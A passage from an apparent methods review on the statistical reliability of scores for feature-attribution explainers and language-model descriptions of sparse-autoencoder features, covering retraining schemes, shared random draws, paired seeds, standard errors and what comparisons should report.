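The p-values are also hard to interpret. If a score is noisy but the small change does not shift it systematically, its p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Faithfulness correlation and pixel-flipping both averaged about 0.5, as such a score should, but MetaQuantus treats 0.5 as halfway between success and failure. A noisy score therefore cannot reach a meta-consistency of 1. Complexity averaged only about 0.2, probably because it has so little noise that the test detects tiny shifts. The four separate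 results are therefore more useful than their average.

The Complexity metric left every rank unchanged, but it rarely gave worse scores to explanations of a disrupted image or network. Hedström and colleagues caution that a reliable score may still not measure what it is supposed to.

### Scores that retrain the model

Removing features produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may drop because the input is unfamiliar and not because the features mattered. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, retrains the model to avoid this problem. The evaluator explains every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from each, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better explainer.

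Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so the accuracy varies between runs even if the explanations are fixed. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each modified dataset and averaged their accuracies.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues also used five repetitions in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), and the extended version (2025) gives the standard deviations. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after removing 90 percent of the pixels. KEAR keeps the highest-ranked pixels, removes the rest and trains a new network. KAFT keeps the same pixels but fine-tunes the original network on a fifth of the training data. KAFT-C fine-tunes only the last layer, on a tenth of the data.

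| Scheme | Better explainers get | Random removal | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | lower accuracy | 63.3 ± 1.8 | 74.1 ± 0.7 | 84.2 ± 0.7 | 79.5 ± 1.6 |
| KEAR | higher accuracy | 63.3 ± 1.8 | 72.6 ± 0.7 | 83.5 ± 0.6 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |
| KAFT | higher accuracy | 42.2 ± 1.3 | 46.4 ± 2.3 | 62.5 ± 1.5 | 70.0 ± 2.6 |
| KAFT-C | higher accuracy | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 19.8 ± 0.6 | 23.9 ± 0.2 | 31.6 ± 0.05 |

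Most of the gaps are far larger than the noise, but a few are not. Under KEAR, Integrated Gradients leads SmoothGrad by 0.4 points, while the difference between two single retrainings has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the true gap is 0.4, one retraining per explainer would put the two in the wrong order about 37 percent of the time. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 37 retrainings per explainer. Cai and colleagues say that Integrated Gradients consistently outperforms the other explainers when the evaluator keeps the top features, but five repetitions do not establish this for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad under KEAR.

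KAFT-C separates the same two explainers by nearly 8 points with very little noise. It freezes all but the last layer, so less can vary between training runs. It is also about 100 times as fast as KEAR, so an evaluator can run many more repetitions.

ROAR's more serious problem is bias. Every explainer in the table did worse than random removal under ROAR, as in Hooker and colleagues' original results. Cai and colleagues attribute this largely to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so the pixels that count against the predicted class stay in the image. On handwritten digits, the leftover pixels of a 7 can form a 1. These shapes differ from class to class, and the retrained network learns to recognise them.

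After ROAR removed the 90 percent of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, a newly trained network still classified 97.0 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 78.6 percent after random removal. The standard deviation of the 97.0 percent accuracy was only 0.13, so more retraining runs would give nearly the same misleading score.

Cai and colleagues judge the schemes partly by whether Integrated Gradients ranks first, because theory suggests that it should. This is a weak test, since Integrated Gradients did barely better than random on one ImageNet transformer under their preferred schemes. Experiments in which the correct ranking is known are more convincing.

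### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *F-Fidelity*. They took explanations from an established explainer and made six versions, replacing between none and 100 percent of each explanation with noise. A good score should rank the six versions from least to most noisy.

F-Fidelity also fine-tunes the network, but only once, on images with randomly chosen parts missing. The evaluator then removes a random portion of the features that an explainer ranks highest, never more than was removed during fine-tuning. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy. Because the fine-tuning does not use any explanations, it avoids another information leak that can occur in ROAR, where the network learns to recognise a class from the pattern of removed pixels.

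The table shows how well each score recovered the true order when it removed the most important features. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse. Plain fidelity removes the features and R-Fidelity removes a random portion of them, both without retraining.

| Images and starting explainer | Plain fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
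| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. When the evaluator removed the least important features first, all four scores recovered the right order on both image datasets. This result supports Cai and colleagues' advice to keep the top features, and the test does not assume that any one explainer is best.

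F-Fidelity did no better than plain fidelity with recurrent networks on two text datasets, probably because these networks are less affected by missing words. Its scores are also still random, because the evaluator draws random masks when scoring. The fine-tuning is random too, and the scores all share one fine-tuned network, so an evaluator who wants to know how much that network affects them has to repeat the fine-tuning as well.

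### Scores from a language model

Researchers often use language models to interpret the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in another model's internal activity. A describing model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "algebraic equations". A scoring model then tests how well the description predicts the feature's activity. Researchers use the average score to compare autoencoder designs.

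Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the autoencoder. They studied one layer each of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, aiming for about 250 active features per experiment. They used four scores:

- Simulation asks the scoring model to predict how strongly the feature responds, and correlates the predictions with the actual activity.
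- Detection asks it to pick out the texts that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing marks words in a text and asks whether they are the ones that the description refers to.
- Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that match the description.

They then varied one choice at a time: the source of the texts (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code), the sample of texts (five random draws of ten from each feature's 100 most activating texts), the describing model (two models), and the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases). The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when features keep their scores and close to 0 when they do not. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

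| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation, detection and purity scores are mostly stable when the wording changes, but none of the four scores is stable when new texts are drawn. The low values for the source of texts are partly legitimate, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code. However, simulation scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, both largely general web text. The wording results may be too favourable, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the purity value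 on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three autoencoder designs and estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance. For simulation scores on Pythia, they attribute 59 percent of the variance to the draw of texts and less than 7 percent to the autoencoder's design. Their appendix gives 50 and 2 percent, which leads to the same conclusion. The appendix shares add up to about 100 percent without including stable differences between features, so they describe only the variance due to the five choices tested. The autoencoder's design had its largest share for detection on Apertus, at 11 percent in the main text and 15 percent in the appendix.

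### A draw that all the features share

Noise in individual features can matter even when researchers compare averages over hundreds of them. The average simulation scores that van der Ben and colleagues report vary far more between draws than the 0.02 or so expected if each of some 240 features had its own independent draw.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
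|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The two models have different features and different autoencoders, but their averages rise and fall together. Most likely, each draw took the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts, for example because the software reused a seed. If so, averaging over more features would not remove the effect of the draw. The three autoencoder designs had average simulation scores of 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76 on Pythia, so a difference between draws could easily be larger than the difference between designs. If researchers use the same positions for every design, much of the shift should cancel.

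The scores of individual features are unstable too. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on Pythia overlapped between draws slightly less than random lists would, which a shift affecting all features equally could not explain, since it would not change their order. Judging from the reported averages and standard deviations, removing the shared shifts would raise the intraclass correlation for simulation on Pythia only to about 0.1.

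Some of this noise probably comes from the small number of texts. The published prompt instructs the scoring model to give one number per text. If each simulation score is a correlation over 10 to 20 texts, its standard error is about 0.2 to 0.3 when the true correlation is near zero.

### The stability check and its limits

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting a difference in scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times while varying one choice, by default which texts are drawn. A score passes if its intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. On their own data, all four scores fall below the correlation threshold on both models when new texts are drawn.

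The second threshold is lenient, because a score can pass it even if most of its top ten features change with every draw. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so two lists that share an average of 0.8 have roughly twice the overlap expected by chance. A researcher who plans to study particular features should look at the overlap itself.

They also recommend that papers report five things:

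- the name, size and subject matter of the text source
- the number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the describing model
- at least one measure of stability

It would make sense to report the scoring model too, because earlier work found that smaller scoring models give lower detection and fuzzing scores. Papers should also state whether the draws were independent across features.

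The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, with between 100 and 267 features per condition. It did not test every combination of choices, so the variance shares are approximate, and van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other scoring models, layers or designs. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini are small models, and a stronger scoring model might be less noisy. The check is practical to run, since the five draws on Pythia took 5,970 model calls and about six hours.

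### Repeating only half of the evaluation

Comparing only the descriptions would miss this noise. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Nearly all of that variation must have come from the scoring. For another feature, switching from the Pile to Wikipedia changed the description from products and services to "disclosures, revelations, or directives", and the score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The new description and the new test texts may both have contributed to the drop, but the experiment cannot separate their effects because each draw or change of source replaced both at once.

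The total variance in evaluation scores comes from differences between explanations and differences between scores of the same explanation, much as LIME's variance comes from both sampling and surrogate fitting. Repeating only the scoring misses the variance between explanations. Rerunning only the explainer, with the masks or test texts fixed, shows how explanations differ on that one test.

Suppose LIME explanations of one instance get faithfulness scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The explanation contributes a variance of 4 to the score, the scoring contributes 12, and the two do not interact. The table shows the variance of the average score under three plans.

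| Plan | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| One explanation, scored 20 times | 4 + 12/20 = 4.6 |
| 20 explanations, all scored with the same masks | 4/20 + 12 = 12.2 |
| Five explanations, each scored with new masks | 16/5 = 3.2 |

The five complete repetitions give the most precise average, although they need only a quarter as many scores. The second plan is the most misleading because its 20 scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, so the analyst would calculate a standard error of about 0.4 when the true one is 3.5.

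## Comparing two explanation methods with repeated runs

To compare two explainers, an analyst scores both on the same instances. Let D be the difference between their scores on one instance, such as explainer A's faithfulness score minus explainer B's. The analyst averages D over N instances and needs to know how far that average might be from the value that unlimited instances and runs would give.

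### The variance of the average difference

D varies partly because A may really be better on some instances and worse on others. Each run also adds noise, from the perturbations and from any random masks in the score. Finally, a shared draw, such as one background sample that the analyst reuses for every instance, can shift all the differences in the same direction. If these effects are independent and add up, then

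Var(average D) = σ²(instances)/N + σ²(runs)/(N·R) + σ²(shared)/S

R is the number of runs per instance and S is the number of independent shared draws. A full repeat redraws everything, including the background rows, so ten full repeats give R = 10 and S = 10. Ten reruns with the same background rows give R = 10 but S = 1.

The shared term measures the effect on D, the difference between the two explainers' scores, rather than on each score. A background sample that raises both scores by the same amount does not change D.

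### More instances or more repeats

Suppose A scores 0.03 higher than B on average, and the standard deviations of D are 0.10 between instances, 0.20 between runs and 0.03 between shared draws. The table compares the true standard error for several designs with the one an analyst would calculate from the spread across instances alone.

| Instances | Runs per instance | Shared draws | True standard error | Calculated from instances alone |
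|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

With 100 instances and one run, the difference of 0.03 is smaller than its standard error. Using ten times as many instances barely reduces the standard error, because the shared draw still contributes 0.03. The analyst's calculation misses this contribution, since a shift common to all instances doesn't change the spread between them. It gives a standard error of 0.007, so the difference seems to be more than four standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.00002, when it is really about one standard error from zero.

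If the two explainers were equally good, this analysis would still show a significant difference at the 5 percent level about 65 percent of the time. Adding instances raises that rate, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the true one doesn't.

Ten full repeats on 100 instances need as many explanations as one run on 1,000, but they halve the standard error. The difference is then about twice its standard error. Allowing for the small number of repeats, the 95 percent interval is roughly −0.001 to 0.061, so even this design does not quite settle which explainer is better. Using 100 new instances in each repeat, as in the last row, is more precise with the same number of explanations, but it explains each instance only once, so the analyst can't tell how much a single explanation varies.

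### When one run is enough

A benchmark with many instances does not need repeated runs to estimate an average score if the run noise is independent from one instance to the next, because the noise averages out. In that case, new instances are a better use of queries than reruns, because they reduce the average's uncertainty from differences between instances as well as from run noise.

An analyst can sometimes make the noise independent across instances by drawing new background rows for each one. The shared effect then becomes ordinary noise that averages out. In the example, one run on 100 instances would have a standard error of 0.023 instead of 0.037, with no extra queries. With 1,000 instances it would be 0.007, and the analyst's calculation would be right. This is impractical when the shared draw takes a lot of computation, as when it involves retraining a network.

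The choice of standard error also depends on what the analyst wants to claim. A bank that uses the same 100 background rows for every applicant can treat them as part of the explainer's settings and ask which explainer is better with those rows. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, similarly distinguish the difference on one fixed test set from the difference over all the test sets that researchers could have drawn. The smaller standard error is valid for the narrower claim, but papers that recommend an explainer usually make the broader one.

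A claim about a single explanation needs repeated runs on that instance, because scores for other instances do not make it more reliable. Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.13 for one applicant. With one run of each explainer, B would still score higher about 26 percent of the time. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce this to about 2 percent.

The same problem affects win rates. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) recommends reporting the share of images on which one explainer scores higher than the other. In the example, if the differences are normally distributed, A is truly better on 62 percent of instances but would win only about 55 percent of single-run comparisons, because run noise pulls the win rate towards one half. A larger benchmark makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

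### Shared draws in published comparisons

If researchers explain every instance using the same trained network but want to draw conclusions about that type of network, the network is also a random draw that all the instances share. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) compares two versions of Grad-CAM on networks that estimate an object's rotation from a photograph. One version explains the sum of the network's raw outputs, and the other explains the rotation calculated from them. The score is how far the predicted rotation moves when the highest-ranked pixels are deleted.

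Grad-CAM makes no random draws, but Bin Zaqy and Bent trained each type of network with five seeds. On ResNet50, the version that explains the rotation led by an average of 7.5 degrees over 4,886 images, and resampling the images gave a 95 percent interval of 7.2 to 7.9 degrees. This version led by 6 to 19 degrees with four of the seeds but trailed by 2 degrees with the fifth. A test across the seeds gave a p-value of 0.094, which implies an interval of roughly −2 to 17 degrees. Resampling the images kept the same five networks, so only the wider interval describes what to expect from new ones.

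The comparison was repeated on networks that estimate where a person is looking. With 90 percent of the pixels deleted, the raw-output version did better by 0.35 degrees. The interval from resampling images was 0.32 to 0.39, but the p-value across seeds was 0.42. An analyst who considered only the variation across images would have reported a reliable difference that may not exist.

The choice of test cases can matter as much. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether SHAP's importance scores for language-model features predict the effects of intervening on those features. The correlation between scores and effects was −0.08 with one seed for choosing the candidate features, but averaged 0.26 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The researchers pooled all ten sets of features into one pass of interventions, which took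 a fraction of the computation of ten separate reruns.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a model trained to write descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. On one of three scores, its descriptions beat those from the Neuronpedia website by 6.7 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 12.7 and a p-value of 0.036. Both the interval and the p-value come from resampling features, which leaves out the randomness of training. A separate experiment with four seeds, on a different language model, gave a standard deviation of 1.8 points for the same score. If the training noise were the same in the main comparison, including it would raise the p-value to about 0.06. On another score, the lead of 24.5 points is far too large for training noise to matter.

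### Giving both explainers the same draws

Sharing a draw between instances is harmful because its effect does not average out. Sharing a draw between the two explainers can be useful because the part of its effect that they have in common cancels when the analyst subtracts the scores. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance for n pairs of runs:

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) · Cov(A, B)

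If both scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, pairing therefore gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs. With no correlation, pairing doesn't change the variance, and with a negative correlation, pairing increases it.

Sharma tested this on a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, running both versions with the same 22 seeds. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one of the government's objectives, the basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by −0.039. The paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

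Using the same random draws for two explainers reduces the variance of their comparison if the draws affect both similarly. Two versions of LIME that differ only in the ridge penalty can use the same perturbations, so a chance imbalance in the sample distorts both fits. An evaluator can also score any two explanations with the same random masks. But giving LIME and KernelSHAP the same seed probably achieves nothing, because they use the random numbers differently.

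In the worked example, the between-run standard deviation of 0.20 could come from the difference between two independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.14. If using the same masks for both methods gave the scores a correlation of 0.75, the 0.20 would fall to 0.10. With 100 instances, one run and no shared background draw, the standard error would then fall from 0.022 to 0.014. With a shared background draw, it would fall only from 0.037 to 0.033, because the background would still contribute most of the variance.

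*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) gives a formula for comparisons in which only some test scenes are shared. If two robots face the same scenes in a fraction p of cases, the variance from differences in difficulty falls by that fraction. The paper also warns that teams may adapt their robots to a test set known in advance. Developers could similarly adapt their explainers to a published set of masks. Drawing new masks for each repeat and using the same ones for both explainers prevents this and keeps the benefit of pairing.

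### Runs are not extra instances

Ten runs on each of 100 applicants give 1,000 differences between the explainers. An analyst who treats these as independent gets a standard error of 0.007, less than half the true 0.015. The runs on one applicant all include that applicant's difference between the explainers, so they provide no information about other applicants. Even unlimited full repeats on these 100 applicants would leave a standard error of 0.01.

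A correct calculation starts with a table that has one row per instance and one column per full repeat. The standard error then follows from

SE² = s²(row averages)/N + s²(column averages)/R − s²(residuals)/(N·R)

Each residual is what remains of a difference after subtracting its row and column effects. Both sets of averages include run noise, so the formula subtracts it once. In the example, this gives 0.00014 + 0.00013 − 0.00004 = 0.00023, and the square root is 0.015.

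For scores without a simple formula, the analyst can use a bootstrap, resampling both instances and repeats with replacement and using the same resampled repeats for every instance. This usually gives a slightly wider interval because it counts the run noise more than once. In the example, the bootstrap standard error would be about 0.017.

Knopov and Shvai tested this kind of interval in simulations of two training methods with no true difference between them. They scored every trained model on the same test items, so each model's training seed affected all of its scores. When the seeds had a large effect, 95 percent intervals from resampling only the items contained the true difference about 53 percent of the time. Averaging over more training runs did not help, since it only made the intervals narrower. Intervals from resampling both runs and items contained the true difference 84 percent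 of the time with two runs per method, and 94 to 95 percent of the time with five to eight.

Two repeats are therefore too few for a bootstrap, and five seems a reasonable minimum. In the simulation, however, five runs were not quite enough when the models' scores on individual items were very highly correlated, with coverage of about 90 percent.

### Repeats as a noise floor

Some comparisons use the absolute size of a change, which is positive even if the change is pure noise. Averaging over more instances does not bring it to zero, so the analyst needs to know how large it would be if nothing had changed. Patel took this noise floor from the repeated runs described earlier, whose median rank correlations were 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

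Replacing ages with the midpoints of three ranges was one of six tests, which used three, five or ten ranges with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its noise floor in all six, though in the weakest case the change was only 2.4 times the floor. LIME's attribution changed by more than its floor in only two tests, both with three ranges. Its change was indistinguishable from the floor in one test and smaller than the floor in the other three. Without repeated runs, LIME's changes might have seemed meaningful in all six.

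A change below the floor can still be a real effect. Patel compared the original and altered inputs with the same seed, so LIME used the same perturbations for both, while the floor comes from runs with different seeds. With identical perturbations and an unchanged model, LIME would return identical attributions. Even its smallest typical change, about 6 percent of the floor, was therefore an effect of the altered ages, although someone comparing two runs with different seeds could not have detected it.

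LIME's rankings agreed better between the original and altered ages, with a median correlation of at least 0.986, than between two runs on the original ages. As Patel points out, this happened because the runs with altered ages shared their perturbations with the runs they were compared to, not because altering the ages made LIME more stable.

The two explainers also used different numbers of model evaluations per explanation. KernelSHAP used 60,000 (1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each), and LIME used 5,000. With 60,000 perturbations, LIME's noise should fall by a factor of about 3.5, which would account for most of the fivefold difference in noise between the two.

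Another reason KernelSHAP's noise floor may be too low is that it apparently includes the noise from sampling coalitions but not from choosing background rows, since the study describes a single set of 40. Drawing new rows for each repeat would probably raise the floor, and the smallest of the six effects might no longer exceed it.

### What the p-values in two image benchmarks cover

Many benchmarks compare explainers with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which assumes that the paired differences are independent. With one run per image, the p-value accounts for variation between images and for run noise that is independent across images. It does not account for variation from random draws shared across images or from retraining the model.

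Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven explainers on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using one trained network. The score measures how well the highlighted area overlaps with the lesion, averaged over many cut-offs. XRAI, which rates regions of the image, came first with 0.184, and LIME came second with 0.141. The p-value for the difference was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

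LIME used 1,000 perturbations and a fixed seed of 42, and the paper reports no reruns of LIME or of the other random explainer, a version of SmoothGrad. Ordinary noise between runs still seems too small to undermine the p-value. LIME's scores had a standard deviation of 0.108 across images, which includes that noise, so independent noise can add at most about 0.005 to the standard error of LIME's average. XRAI's lead was about nine times that.

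A shared effect is harder to rule out because the paper does not report whether the seed restarted for every image, but such an effect would have to be large to explain a lead of 0.043. The p-value also does not show whether XRAI would still score higher on a retrained network, or whether the explanations are faithful. A network may rely on skin outside the lesion, in which case an accurate explanation would get a low score.

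Gevaert and colleagues ran a much larger benchmark, with 14 explainers and 256 images from each of eight datasets. They tested every explainer against the same baseline of random attributions, which made the results easier to compare. They drew the baseline once per image, which is enough for this test because the draws are independent across images.

Several of the explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, are random, but the paper reports no reruns of them. It does repeat the calculation of two scores 100 times on the same 256 images, which measures noise in the scoring but not in the explainers. The first score, Sensitivity-n, removes random sets of pixels and works much like faithfulness correlation. The second removes random patches instead and had a much better signal-to-noise ratio on large images.

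Most scores ranked the explainers inconsistently from image to image, and Gevaert and colleagues conclude that researchers need statistical tests to draw conclusions about a whole dataset. That advice is sound, but without reruns we can't tell what caused the inconsistency. Different explainers may suit different images, or the rankings may change whenever someone reruns the explainers and scores. Repeating the whole benchmark on a few dozen images would show how much of the inconsistency is noise.

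The paper also mentions no correction for multiple comparisons, although it covers more than 1,300 combinations of explainer, score and dataset. At its significance level of 1 percent, about 13 of those would be significant by chance even if no explainer beat the random baseline. This hardly changes the overall conclusion, since many explainers did beat the baseline, but it is a reason to be cautious about any single result.

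### Planning a comparison

A pilot study with a few full repeats on a few dozen instances gives rough values for the three standard deviations, which can then be used in the variance formula to decide how to divide the budget. In the example, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference of 0.03 at the 5 percent level requires a standard error of about 0.011.

| Instances | Full repeats needed | Explanations per explainer |
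|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 89 | 8,900 |
| 200 | about 17 | 3,400 |
| 400 | about 11 | 4,400 |

With 100 instances, the between-instance term accounts for almost all the variance allowed, so the other terms have to be tiny. With 400, that term is already small, and many of the explanations only reduce it further.

Studies planned from pilots tend to be too small. Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 small image networks that differed only in their training seeds. They used pilots of five runs per method to plan studies that should have succeeded 80 percent of the time. Two thirds of the pilots led to plans with too few runs, and the studies succeeded only 60 to 66 percent of the time. Planning with the upper 80 percent confidence limit of the pilot variance, instead of the estimate itself, raised the success rate to 78 to 80 percent.

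Both explainers should have the same number of model queries per explanation. That number should include the queries used for every background row and for any search for good settings, such as *OptiLIME*'s search for a kernel width. If users are expected to have different budgets, comparing the explainers at two or three budgets is useful, because the noisier explainer at 1,000 queries may be the better one at 50,000.

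Seven explainers make 21 pairs, so the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Aksoy and Patel both use Holm's method, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The method does not require independent tests, so it suits benchmarks that reuse the same instances. But it cannot correct p-values that are too small because they were computed without accounting for a shared draw.

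### Ties

Explainers often give many features an attribution of exactly zero, and the software then has to break the ties. Bin Zaqy and Bent found this when they compared two heatmaps that should rank pixels identically, because one is a positive multiple of the other. Between 6 and 50 percent of the pixels had an attribution of zero. After 90 percent of the pixels were deleted, the heatmaps' average scores differed (4.38 and 4.30), mainly because the software broke the ties differently. Patel avoided the problem by switching off a feature-selection step in KernelSHAP that can set attributions to zero. Where ties remain, the analyst can put the tied features in a new random order for each repeat, so that the spread between repeats includes the effect of tie-breaking.

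A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two explainers perform equally well. Aksoy found no significant difference between Grad-CAM and the SmoothGrad variant, which could mean that they are equally good or that the test could not detect a difference. To show that two explainers are practically equivalent, the analyst chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter and checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions. In the worked example with ten full repeats, the interval is about 0.004 to 0.056, so the explainers count as equivalent with a limit of 0.06 but not with a limit of 0.05.

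Showing that two methods are equivalent can take many runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods whose scores differed by 0.006. The limit for equivalence was 0.01, and each method was run twice. They estimated that the study had only about a 3 percent chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were identical, and that it would have needed about 12 runs per method for an 80 percent chance.

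### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison if the paper gives:

- the number of instances, runs per instance and independent shared draws
- the number of model queries per explanation for each explainer
- the average difference, its confidence interval, and whether the interval comes from resampling instances, repeats or both
- each explainer's standard deviation between runs on the same instance
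- the seeds, the random draws they control, and any draws that the two explainers had in common
- the number of comparisons and the correction for them
- the rule for breaking ties

It also helps to publish every instance's score from every repeat. Readers can then calculate the standard error themselves, or check how often the better explainer outperforms the other on the kind of instance they care about.
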